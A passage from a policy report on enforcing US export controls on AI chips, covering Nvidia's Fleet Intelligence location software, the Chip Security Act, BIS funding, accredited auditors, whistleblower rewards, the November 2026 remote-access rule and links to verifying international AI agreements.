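Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence was already monitoring more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is good evidence that the software runs at scale and that some customers find it useful, but very weak evidence about smuggling, because these customers chose to install it and a smuggler had no reason to. It is unclear from the figure how many of the GPUs are outside the United States or new enough to attest. The total is also small compared with the fleet Nvidia has to track. Nvidia's own cloud operation runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs,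 and the company counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites alone.

A more useful figure would be the share of GPUs sold to foreign neoclouds that report regularly, because an enforcer could then ask about the rest.

### Did the threat of a law cause this?

| Date | Nvidia | Congress and the administration |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | Lawmakers introduce the Chip Security Act |
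| July 2025 | | White House AI plan calls for exploring location verification |
| August 2025 | Rejects kill switches but accepts optional software | |
| December 2025 | Confirms that it has built optional location software | |
| March 2026 | | House committee approves the Act, 42 to 0 |
| May 2026 | Releases Fleet Intelligence | |
| July 2026 | | News that the Act will be in the Senate's package for the defence bill |
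| 19 November 2026 | | Remote-access rule takes effect |
| 30 November 2026 | Announces the requirement for foreign neoclouds | |
| 1–3 December 2026 | | Huang testifies; the last senator clears the Act for the defence bill |

Nvidia would probably have released monitoring software without any bill, because data centres lose money when GPUs overheat, slow down or sit idle. It developed Fleet Intelligence with feedback from two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, and Lambda's chief scientific officer praised its alerts for catching early signs of failure. The service also gives Nvidia anonymous fault data from across its customers, which it plans to use to predict breakdowns. TechSpot describes the service as the link between Nvidia's existing tools for diagnosing individual machines and for scheduling work.

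The location estimate is harder to explain commercially, because a company usually knows which country its own data centre is in. The estimate can still have business uses, for example when a customer renting GPUs needs to keep its data in a particular country. Google was tracking the location of its own AI chips for security purposes before Congress considered the Act, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). But a measurement that the owner cannot easily falsify is mainly useful to somebody who does not trust the owner, such as a regulator or supplier.

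The dates do not show when Nvidia decided to build the software. The company was demonstrating it privately in the months before December 2025, after lawmakers had introduced the Act. Nvidia may have been reacting to the bill, or it may already have been working on monitoring software and added a timing feature, which would not have taken long if the GPUs could already supply the data.

Nvidia changed how it described the product. Its announcements of December 2025 and May 2026 discuss heat, power and faults, and neither mentions smuggling or export controls. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia presented the same product as a secure way to verify the location and identity of customers' hardware for US export compliance.

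The strongest evidence of political pressure is that Nvidia made the tool compulsory, and only for foreign neoclouds. If Nvidia had wanted better fault data, it would have wanted it from American neoclouds too. The requirement was also a change of position from August 2025, when Reber defended software that customers chose to use.

The Chip Security Act may not have been the main source of the pressure. Nvidia made its announcement a week after its board reinstated Huang and on the eve of his testimony to Congress. The remote-access rule had just given its suppliers new reasons to find out about foreign data centres. Nvidia announced other compliance measures the same day, including a chief compliance officer and a team to assess the national security risks of its products and customers. These look like a response to a scandal, and Nvidia might have announced them even if the Act had stalled.

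The Act gave Nvidia a motive that the scandal did not. If it passed, Commerce would decide which chip security mechanisms were good enough, and officials would find it easier to approve one that foreign neoclouds were already using. Nvidia would also avoid having to adopt somebody else's system. This is an inference from Nvidia's interests, since nobody has published evidence of its internal reasoning. The Act was probably one of several sources of pressure from Washington that turned an optional product into a compulsory one for some customers.

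### AMD, Google and the others

Nvidia's competitors have done less in public. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes AMD and Intel as building competing GPU monitoring tools, which supports the view that such software has a market apart from export controls. Monitoring a chip's health does not verify its location, though, so these tools are not evidence that either company is preparing for the Act.

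Google's position is different because it keeps most of its AI chips in its own data centres and rents out access to them. It can track them without asking customers to install anything, and a location rule for exported chips would be a small burden. For a company like Google, the harder task is knowing who is renting the chips.

Chipmakers' uneven response could weaken enforcement, because smugglers could switch to AMD chips if only Nvidia's customers face a compulsory check. However, Nvidia chips dominate the known smuggling cases, which suggests that smugglers' customers strongly prefer them. Nvidia might come to prefer a legal requirement because it would apply to every American chipmaker.

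### What can an outsider verify?

Suppose a BIS officer visits a neocloud in Malaysia that bought 5,000 Blackwell GPUs. The operator produces a signed Fleet Intelligence report that lists 4,000 of them, all of which passed the integrity check.

The report would be strong evidence that 4,000 genuine GPUs exist and that the operator controls them, because faking it would require extracting keys from the chips or getting help from inside Nvidia. Whether it also shows that the GPUs are in Malaysia depends on where the location entry comes from. If the entry repeats the operator's own label, the officer learns no more than from a written declaration.

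The officer would also need to ask about the other 1,000. Operators choose which machines to enrol, so a GPU that went straight to China would never appear. The gap would show up only in a comparison with sales records, which Nvidia or the server builder would have to supply. Since version 1.7, operators can also have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for a set period. This is convenient for honest customers, but an enforcer would want to know about machines that go offline. Fleet Intelligence logs these removals, and the machines still appear in inventory reports. By default, though, the service keeps data for only 365 days, and the orders in the Super Micro case ran over two years, so an export rule would have to set a longer period.

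Nvidia controls almost every step. It makes the chip, issues the certificate, holds the reference values, runs the servers and signs the report. Publishing the agent's source code helps, but outsiders could already have examined the agent more easily than any other part. An independent verifier would not entirely remove this dependence on Nvidia. Intel's verifier can check an Nvidia GPU's evidence on Intel's machines, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. BIS could at least run its own landmark servers and time the replies itself, so that it relied on Nvidia only for the chip's identity and not for its location.

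Nvidia profits from sales to foreign neoclouds, so it has a reason not to scrutinize good customers too closely. But its liability after resale depends on what it knew, and a chipmaker that receives daily data from a customer's servers will find it harder to claim ignorance. Nvidia has therefore taken on some legal risk by requiring Fleet Intelligence. It could reduce that risk by collecting less data or leaving customers to interpret it. BIS would be wise to specify what Nvidia must collect and when it must report a problem.

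These weaknesses are manageable for an American agency because BIS can inspect the building, and prosecutors can subpoena Nvidia's records if a report looks wrong. A government without those powers would have to trust what Nvidia told it.

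## Who would pay for verification tools, and who would sell them?

BIS would depend less on Nvidia if the agency or an independent company ran the landmark servers. Either way, exporters would have to pay for most of the tools, because BIS is asking Congress for money mainly to hire investigators. Suppliers can't hope to earn more than exporters spend on compliance, and exporters may not spend much on a location check.

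### What would BIS do with a bigger budget?

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, rising by $97 million, but AI chips were not the main reason. GAO found that about 60 percent of the increase came in 2022 and 2023. BIS spent it mostly on export controls against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and on a new office that protects the information technology supply chain. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its needs once a year, when it wrote its budget request. A company that wants to sell to the bureau therefore has little idea what the bureau will need in three years.

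More recent requests have concentrated on enforcement, and Congress has only partly funded them. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for $303 million, up from about $191 million at the time. The request included $106 million for 226 positions that would add agents at home and more than double the number of export control officers abroad. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress eventually provided $235 million, which gave BIS about 40 percent of the increase it wanted.

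In support of the fiscal 2027 request, Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Most of the $215 million increase would pay for new staff. The enforcement unit would gain $179 million and 370 positions: 290 agents, 23 support specialists and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases. The agents and support specialists account for nearly $152 million, which leaves about $27 million for the other 57, so both groups cost a little under $500,000 per position. A further $11.7 million would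 pay for 38 engineers and technical experts, and $20 million would go to work on tariffs under Section 232, a trade law concerned with national security. These items account for all but about $4 million of the increase.

The cost of each position could include some money for tools. The enforcement unit already spends about $408,000 per position, while CBO puts the average compensation of extra BIS staff at $240,000. The difference presumably covers travel, offices, equipment and software. But neither Kessler's testimony nor the published summaries of the request mention verification tools or separate technology from other running costs. The 38 engineers might help a supplier more, because BIS needs people who can judge whether a location check works before it can safely accept one.

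Congress has not yet provided the $450 million. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* includes the full amount, even though it cuts the Commerce Department's overall funding by 8.8 percent. But by late November 2026 the full House had passed only three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap law was keeping agencies at roughly their fiscal 2026 funding until 11 December.

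Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another funding extension to February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Fiscal 2027 began in October, so BIS could operate on the previous year's budget for about half the year. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December, the bureau will probably start writing the rule with its current staff.

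### Could fines pay for enforcement?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through higher fines, Roll Call reports. Recent totals seem to support his claim. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and Kessler said in July that the 2026 total was already double the 2025 total. The 2025 penalties were more than two and a half times the enforcement unit's current budget.

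However, none of the three settlements Kessler named was for smuggling AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, Cadence $95 million over chip design software, and Bosch $36 million over micro-electronics and automotive software. Unlike these large companies, a shell company in Malaysia that has shut its office and disappeared cannot pay, so catching more chip smugglers might bring in very little money.

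Fines do not automatically go into the bureau's budget. According to CBO, the government records penalties as revenue and can spend only a portion of them without a new appropriation. CBO expects the Chip Security Act to expose very few additional people and companies to penalties, so the act's effect on revenue would be insignificant.

### What does the Chip Security Act cost the government?

On 1 May 2026, CBO estimated that the House committee's version of the Act would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031. All of it would pay for ten extra BIS employees, at a total of $2.4 million a year for about five years. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports that Congress wants. The estimate includes nothing for landmark servers, software or outside auditors. The annual cost is about half a percent of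 BIS's requested budget, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The $12 million estimate leaves out what security mechanisms would cost exporters. Federal law requires CBO to report whether a bill places costly new mandates on companies. Exporters of these chips already need a licence and are not entitled to one, so CBO does not count new licence conditions as mandates. The only mandate it found was a requirement for companies that don't need a licence to give Commerce information on request. It thought these companies would already have the information and that complying would cost less than $214 million a year, the level at which a private mandate counts as large.

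CBO's estimate also covered the committee's text. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would give Commerce more studies to carry out, which would presumably take more staff time. Even if the amendment doubled the estimated cost, the extra money would pay for analysts. The federal government would set the requirement, and companies would have to buy whatever they need to meet it.

### How cheap is the duty to meet?

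A location check would cost an exporter very little. The IAPS estimates for the firmware and the landmark servers, which Avellar and Grunewald also use, add up to roughly $13 million to $63 million over five years.

The most expensive version of the landmark network would cost $12.5 million a year, about 0.3 percent of what Megaspeed alone spent on Nvidia hardware, and it would serve every customer. That is $125 per chip per year if the network covered 100,000 chips, or $12.50 if it covered a million.

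Following up on chips that stop replying would add to the cost. If data centres replace about 0.45 percent of their GPUs each year, about 4,500 of every million tracked chips would stop replying each year for this innocent reason. At two hours each, resolving these cases would take about five full-time staff. Power cuts, network faults and resales would add many more cases, but the total cost would probably still be small compared with chip sales.

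Nvidia appears to agree that the work is manageable. Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the bill's measures with the company's technical representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (relayed in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has a reason to report the conversation favourably, but his account fits what Nvidia has since built.

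The low cost is good news for supporters of the Act, but it means the Act would provide little money for new technology. If six companies split the $12.5 million annual landmark budget equally, each would receive about $2 million a year and would have to rent servers out of that. They might receive nothing, because Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to write the firmware and set up the landmark network themselves.

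A supplier can sometimes charge much more than a service costs to provide if the law requires the service and the customer has no alternative, but exporters may have several alternatives. Depending on the final text and on what Commerce decides, they may be able to send auditors or sign certifications, and Nvidia already gives its monitoring software to customers free. An outside company would therefore compete with a free product from the only firm that can update the chip. BIS could change this by requiring the company that times the replies to be independent of the chip seller, so that chipmakers would have to buy the service from another company.

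Exporters have little reason to buy even a cheap verification tool unless they are required to. A chipmaker generally still gets paid for a chip that is later smuggled, because the first sale is usually genuine. For the US government, however, the smuggling is a serious loss. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 to one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers.

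### Who would do the work?

Avellar and Grunewald say who could carry out each task, which gives a rough idea of where the money would go. The last column is an inference from their assignments.

| Task | Who would do it | Who could earn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware that answers location checks | Chip manufacturers | Nobody outside the company |
| Landmark servers | Chip manufacturers | Companies that rent out servers, perhaps a location specialist |
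| Site visits and video inspections | BIS or accredited auditors | Auditing firms |
| Screening customers | Exporters, accredited auditors or accredited software platforms | Business-data companies |
| Registry of chips and their owners | BIS | A software contractor, if BIS hires one |
| Reports on computing power sold to each customer | Cloud companies, with auditors as possible reviewers | Auditing firms |

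Auditors and business-data companies have more to gain than chip engineers. Software for screening customers is already on sale. Avellar and Grunewald name SolidIntel, AEB and WireScreen as platforms that could search company records for hidden links to restricted buyers. These platforms' main weakness is that they may miss a well-hidden owner if their data is old or incomplete, so BIS might eventually have to accredit them too.

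Some companies sell information about other companies and their owners rather than tools that verify chips. They don't need the Chip Security Act to create demand, because the remote-access rule already gives chip suppliers a reason to buy from them.

### What do the location companies want?

Six technology-tracking firms endorsed the Chip Security Act in June 2026, according to OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Their support suggests that they expect the Act to bring them business. It is much weaker evidence that the technology works against smugglers, since a company can profit from a mandate even if its product catches no one.

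GeoComply is the clearest example of a seller arguing for a mandate. The cybersecurity company locates devices for customers in highly regulated industries and says its technology runs on more than 200 million devices. In February 2026 it published *The Chip Security Act* (2026) with the American Security Fund, a non-profit that promotes American leadership in technology. GeoComply urged Congress to pass the bill of that name and make location verification a core part of export controls. It acknowledged that exporters could choose inspections but predicted that location verification would "likely be the primary monitoring technique". GeoComply has a commercial interest in that outcome, and the bill's texts leave room for Commerce to choose otherwise.

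GeoComply describes a timing check much like the one IAPS proposed, with "ground truth" servers in friendly countries. These servers would also ping one another, so if attackers took over one, its timings would no longer agree with the others. This network is the part an outside company could most plausibly sell, because it needs no access to the chip's design once the chip can sign a reply. GeoComply's paper does not announce such a product or give a price. The company also could not reuse everything it sells now, because AI chips need a different method from phones and laptops.

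GeoComply cites financial sanctions as evidence that regulation can create a market for location technology. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) expects online financial companies to know whether their users are in heavily sanctioned countries, and recommends using location data to find out. GeoComply says US authorities have issued billions of dollars in fines over the last five years to financial institutions that served people in such countries. Companies that fear fines of that size will pay for tools that help avoid them.

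Banks' use of phone-location technology is a good precedent for demand, but a weaker one for outside suppliers. A bank does not make its customers' phones, so it has to get location technology from someone who understands many kinds of device, whereas Nvidia already controls almost every step of checking its own chips. There are also very few large chipmakers, so losing one customer could mean losing most of the market. An outside company would have a better chance with a system that covers both Nvidia and AMD chips, or with BIS as its customer.

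### Auditors for hire

To make up for BIS's shortage of staff, Avellar and Grunewald propose letting private auditors do much of the checking. BIS would accredit the auditors, as governments accredit firms to inspect other kinds of goods, and exporters could use them to show that they were following the rules. No such system exists. Onni Aarne and Grunewald set out the proposal for "market-powered" enforcement in a separate IAPS report in March 2026.

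An audit of a data centre would go roughly as follows.

1. The company sends the auditor its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, its delivery records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will show the auditor round.
2. The auditor checks those credentials on arrival, which is a response to the impostor in the Super Micro case, then compares a random sample of chips with the list and tests that the machines work.
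3. The auditor photographs the equipment and uploads a report listing any discrepancies, which BIS can use to decide whether to investigate or renew a licence.

Auditors could also check the exporter. When a customer bought more than a set number of restricted chips in a year, the exporter would have to file a report on that customer's owners, sites and intended use. Software at BIS would compare the reports with licences and shipping records and flag any large customer that had no report. Auditors would look for exporters that had deliberately avoided learning who their customers were.

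The remote-access rule could make a third kind of audit useful. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies calculate how much computing each large customer has used:

computing used = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds in use × number of chips

This measures total work, which would suit a limit on the size of a training run. The November rule sets its threshold in computing power, which is a rate, so an auditor would mainly need to know how many chips of each kind restricted customers could use at the same time. The same allocation logs and billing records would help with both. A customer could still split its work among several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

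Suppose that 500 foreign data centres each needed two visits a year, and that each visit took two auditors one week. That would be 2,000 weeks of work a year, enough for about 43 full-time auditors. At CBO's figure of $240,000 each, they would cost around $10 million a year before travel. This hypothetical market would be about as large as the one for the most expensive landmark network, but auditors would receive nearly all the money because no chipmaker offers free audits.

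The proposal's weak point is that an exporter who chooses and pays its own auditor will tend to prefer a lenient one, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing accreditation would discourage this, but only if BIS sometimes re-inspects sites and catches careless auditors. BIS could also assign auditors at random and bill the exporter, which would remove much of the conflict of interest but also some of the competition that makes the proposal attractive.

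Auditors would create some work for software companies too. Export filings are confidential, so BIS would need a secure way to share them with auditors. It would also need an online system to receive documents, and Avellar and Grunewald think large language models could help review them. They describe the bureau's existing technology as outdated but do not estimate what the new system would cost. The published accounts of the fiscal 2027 request do not mention such a system.

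Audits also miss what happens between visits. GeoComply cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used Nvidia chips that had passed inspection in data centres abroad before smugglers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. If the report is right, an auditor who came before the move would have found nothing wrong, whereas chips required to reply every day would have stopped replying within a day or so. This is the best commercial argument for continuous checks, and it is strongest for the buyers BIS trusts least.

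### Paying people to report smugglers

Congress is also considering a way to find smugglers that needs no chip technology. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. When the Senate passed the bill, it still needed a House vote and the president's signature, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for tips, and a new fund would receive fines from export violations.

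Someone whose tip led to a penalty the size of the Applied Materials settlement would earn a reward of between $25 million and $76 million. The lower figure is about twice what CBO expects the Chip Security Act to cost the government over five years.

Liability after resale depends on knowledge. A failed location check shows at most that a chip is missing, but a tip from an employee who saw the relevant emails can identify who knew. In the Super Micro case, people outside the alleged plot presumably noticed the replica servers. However, small shell companies may have no employees who aren't involved, and a tip usually arrives after the first chips are gone.

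Whistleblower tips and failed location checks would compete for the same investigators. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of any tip it judged credible, and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Kessler says his officials already have more leads than they can handle. If hundreds of credible tips arrived, agents might have to put failed location checks aside, because the Chip Security Act places the reporting duty on companies and most versions include little about how fast BIS must respond.

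An earlier Senate committee amendment by Rounds and Senator Martin Heinrich encouraged BIS to set aside resources for tips and to report how much money it would need, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). The bill's fund might help, but BIS would still need time to hire and train agents.

### Is anyone paying for research?

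A search found no government or private research grants or contracts whose stated purpose is enforcing chip export controls. Some may exist, since agencies do not announce every contract and companies rarely announce their research budgets. IAPS and CSET have both published studies of location checks, but these are policy analysis, which costs much less than building secure hardware and testing it against attackers.

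Commerce would have to use existing budgets, some of which are shrinking, to pay for the research that the June 2026 amendment tells it to support. The House committee's spending bill would cut the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of Commerce that develops technical standards, by nearly 30 percent to $1.3 billion. The 38 new experts at BIS would be fully occupied with licensing decisions and criminal cases.

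An independent developer of tamper-resistant hardware would have to fund several years of work from other sources before earning any income from export enforcement. That income would depend on the Commerce Department requiring such hardware and on chipmakers buying it instead of designing their own.

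## Would tools built for US enforcement serve an international agreement?

Spending on export enforcement goes mostly to customer records, auditors and software that chipmakers write themselves. An international agreement on AI could use some of this work, but verifying it would be harder. Export officers check whether a company has let chips or computing power reach a forbidden buyer, while treaty verifiers would need to check whether a government is secretly training a model it promised not to train. That government may control the data centre, its staff and perhaps the chipmaker.

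### What would an agreement have to check?

As an example of a treaty rule, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that states might have to test future AI models for how much they would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying them widely. To check compliance, a verifier would have to know which models, data and code the other state had used. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four tasks:

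1. confirm that the models and outputs a state declares came from the computing work it declares;
2. confirm that test results, and other claims about those models, are true;
3. confirm that the declared work accounts for all the use of the data centres the verifier knows about;
4. confirm that the state has no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, with which it could break the rule.

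They consider only work that takes thousands of AI chips several months. Scher and Thiergart use a cap on the size of training runs as their example. This cap requires less information about the model but just as much about the chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking chip production, but only three include export controls on AI chips. Most of the proposals call for information about chips, which export controls produce as a by-product.

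| | What an agreement would need | What US export enforcement produces |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | The building, in every participating country | Evidence that exported chips are not in China |
| How many exist | A count that starts at the factory | Records of chips sold abroad |
| What they run | Evidence about each large training run | Who rents chips abroad, and how many |
| Whether any are hidden | A search for undeclared chips in each country | Investigations of missing exports |
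| Who is checked | A state | A company |
| Who runs the check | Both sides, or a body that both accept | Chipmakers, exporters, auditors or BIS |
| Whether it is mutual | Yes | No |
| Chips covered | Every maker's, in every participating country | Mostly American-designed chips outside the United States |
| Likely attacker | A government, perhaps with the chipmaker's help | Smugglers, some with links to a state |

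The difference in the first row is larger than it looks, because even the 79 km limit from the B200 trial leaves a circle of nearly 20,000 square kilometres, in which a government could have both a declared data centre and a secret one. A treaty verifier would have to visit the building. After that, regular replies from each chip could show that it had not moved far, so inspectors could visit less often.

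Counting chips is easiest at the factory because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. US export rules already require a little reporting at this point. Avellar and Grunewald mention that certain chip factories must send BIS quarterly reports on some of the chip designers they work for. These reports cover who the designers are, but a treaty would also need the number of chips, including those that go to American buyers.

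Export enforcement helps most directly with hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspecting declared data centres works only if chips aren't being smuggled elsewhere, so every shipment that BIS stops leaves fewer chips for a treaty inspector to find. Those chips would be hard to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of an agreement.

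### When the suspect is a government

A Chinese verifier checking American data centres would have none of BIS's legal power over Nvidia, and would see Nvidia as controlled by the state being checked. The US government could in principle order Nvidia to certify a key held in some other machine, and the location check would pass. An American verifier would have the same worry about Huawei.

Avellar and Grunewald designed their methods with shell companies, brokers, and well-resourced, state-linked buyers in mind. Even the strongest of these buyers has to get past the chipmaker's security, but a government that broke a treaty might have the chipmaker's help. It could also silence employees who noticed the violation.

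The Chip Security Act covers neither of the two groups of chips that would matter most in a US–China agreement. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so it would give a Chinese negotiator no information about American data centres. It also wouldn't cover the hundreds of thousands of processors that Huawei sells in China, because no American exporter is involved and nobody would be required to make those chips respond to a landmark server.

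Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if states built it fully:

- security features inside the chip, which could keep a record of what it does;
- taps on the network cables between chips, which could compare the traffic with the declared work;
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with re-running part of the declared work on a separate computer;
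- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

US export enforcement makes some use of half of these methods. It encourages chipmakers to improve the identity checks in their chips, relies on interviews in investigations, and may soon pay whistleblowers. However, no export rule requires network taps or power sensors, which Baker and colleagues think could work with chips already in use. Nvidia's identity checks do not record what a chip computes.

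Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-, cable- and sensor-based verification layers until there is substantial research progress. They name government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as possible funders, and do not rely on export enforcement for funding. The layers that rely on people could be ready much sooner, but their strength depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

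### What the remote-access rule requires

Since 19 November 2026, US enforcement has come closer to addressing what chips are used for. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), developers had built data centres in neighbouring countries to rent computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips. The remote-access rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026) requires a licence to supply such a data centre if it rents those companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance.

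Several details make the rule hard to avoid by restructuring a business. Computing power counts towards the threshold even if it is spread over "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share resources and balance their workloads as one. BIS also treats a later switch to serving Chinese customers above the threshold as a new transfer of the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that this applies even to an operator that did not help import the chips, and that American operators abroad are not exempt. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or face restrictions on future exports.

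Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers developers of any nationality that train or provide models for a company based in a restricted country.

Suppose a data centre in Johor rents 400 H100s to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, and 400 more to an independent Singaporean developer. Each H100 counts for about 16,000 points, so the subsidiary has 6.4 million and needs no licence. But if the developer is training a model for the same Chinese company, the total is 12.8 million and the next shipment of chips to the data centre needs a licence. A supplier could find the subsidiary's owner in company records and the number of chips in rental logs, but neither would show whom the developer was working for. To learn that, the supplier would have to see the contract, ask the developer, or find out something about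 the model.

BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to share these records, WilmerHale and Katten say the supplier is presumed to know of a violation, while National Law Review calls the refusal a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Either way, the supplier needs the records to complete the sale. This adds to the demand for ownership-tracing software and gives auditors a customer list to vouch for, although the rule does not require an independent audit.

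BIS has set similar conditions for chips sold to China itself. Under its January 2026 rule, H200 sellers must meet requirements for customer checks and remote-access safeguards before BIS will review their licence applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The legal basis for the November rule is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it explicit authority over cloud access, apparently because it believed it needed such a law. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by mid-November. BIS now claims that some renting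 of computing capacity has been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change the threshold. A supplier that bought an expensive customer-checking system this winter would be taking some risk that a court or BIS might make it unnecessary.

### From rental records to a training run

The rule's threshold is a rate of computation and a cap on training runs would limit total computation, but the two are easy to relate. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, 12 million points is 750,000 trillion operations a second. A customer running that much hardware at 40 percent of its peak speed would need nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes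 that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

By that standard BIS's limit is strict, well below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues have in mind. But a customer could finish in about a month by renting from 13 companies, if it could combine their chips efficiently. The threshold counts linked data centres together, but unless cloud companies share information, each may not know that the customer is linking their data centres over the internet.

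A cluster of 750 H100s is also far too small for satellites to identify reliably, because it needs only about three-quarters of a megawatt by the conversion that Koopmanschap and Barten use. For clusters this small, an enforcer depends on records that data centres keep and could falsify.

A treaty would also need a way to check how chips are used. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100s and a verifier wants to rule out a forbidden training run over 90 days. The data centre had 900,000 chip-days available, and its logs record 810,000 chip-days of permitted work, such as answering users' questions. The remaining 90,000 equal 1,000 chips running for the whole period, which at 40 percent of peak speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations, the unexplained chip time is not enough for a violation.

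Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". An export auditor could do the arithmetic from the allocation logs and bills that Avellar and Grunewald recommend collecting twice a year. But the conclusion is true only if the 810,000 chip-days were permitted work, and a government hiding a training run would label it as something else. The verifier would have to check the label, perhaps by re-running a sample of the work in a computing centre that both sides trusted, or by comparing network traffic with what the declared job should produce. Rental records don't include the information needed for these checks, and export enforcers have not needed it, because a Chinese company over the threshold is a problem whatever it is running.

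The one exception is that the November rule requires no licence for computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest things like products and videos. Legality then depends on what the chips are doing, and a company like ByteDance would have a strong reason to claim that a cluster was only recommending videos. BIS asks for a filing. If it began asking for proof, it would create a small market for technology that can tell one kind of AI work from another without exposing the customer's data. A treaty would need very similar technology, so I would watch this exemption more closely than the better-known location checks.

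Licence conditions could have the same effect, since BIS reviews applications under the rule case by case and could ask a data centre to show what its Chinese customers run. Checks on quantity will miss some of the worst uses. Avellar and Grunewald warn that work such as developing weapons of mass destruction may not need exceptional computing power, and that a front company with a plausible line of business could probably pass a check on its declared purpose.

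### China's questions about the H20

The Chinese government has already objected to the idea of American chip tracking. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China, and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in advanced chips and said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

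Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did. Over the following weeks, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

The Chip Security Act was then an 11-week-old bill that no committee had approved, and it would not have applied to H20s already in China. The proposal alone gave the regulator a public reason for suspicion, but suspicion of tracking may not have been its main motive. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and it had good commercial reasons not to rely on the H20, because the United States had blocked sales in April and then said in July that it would allow them again. The episode is decent evidence that American tracking proposals cause political problems in China, but poor evidence about how Chinese negotiators would respond to a check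 that applied equally to both countries, because nobody had offered them one.

### Does enforcement spoil the tools for a treaty?

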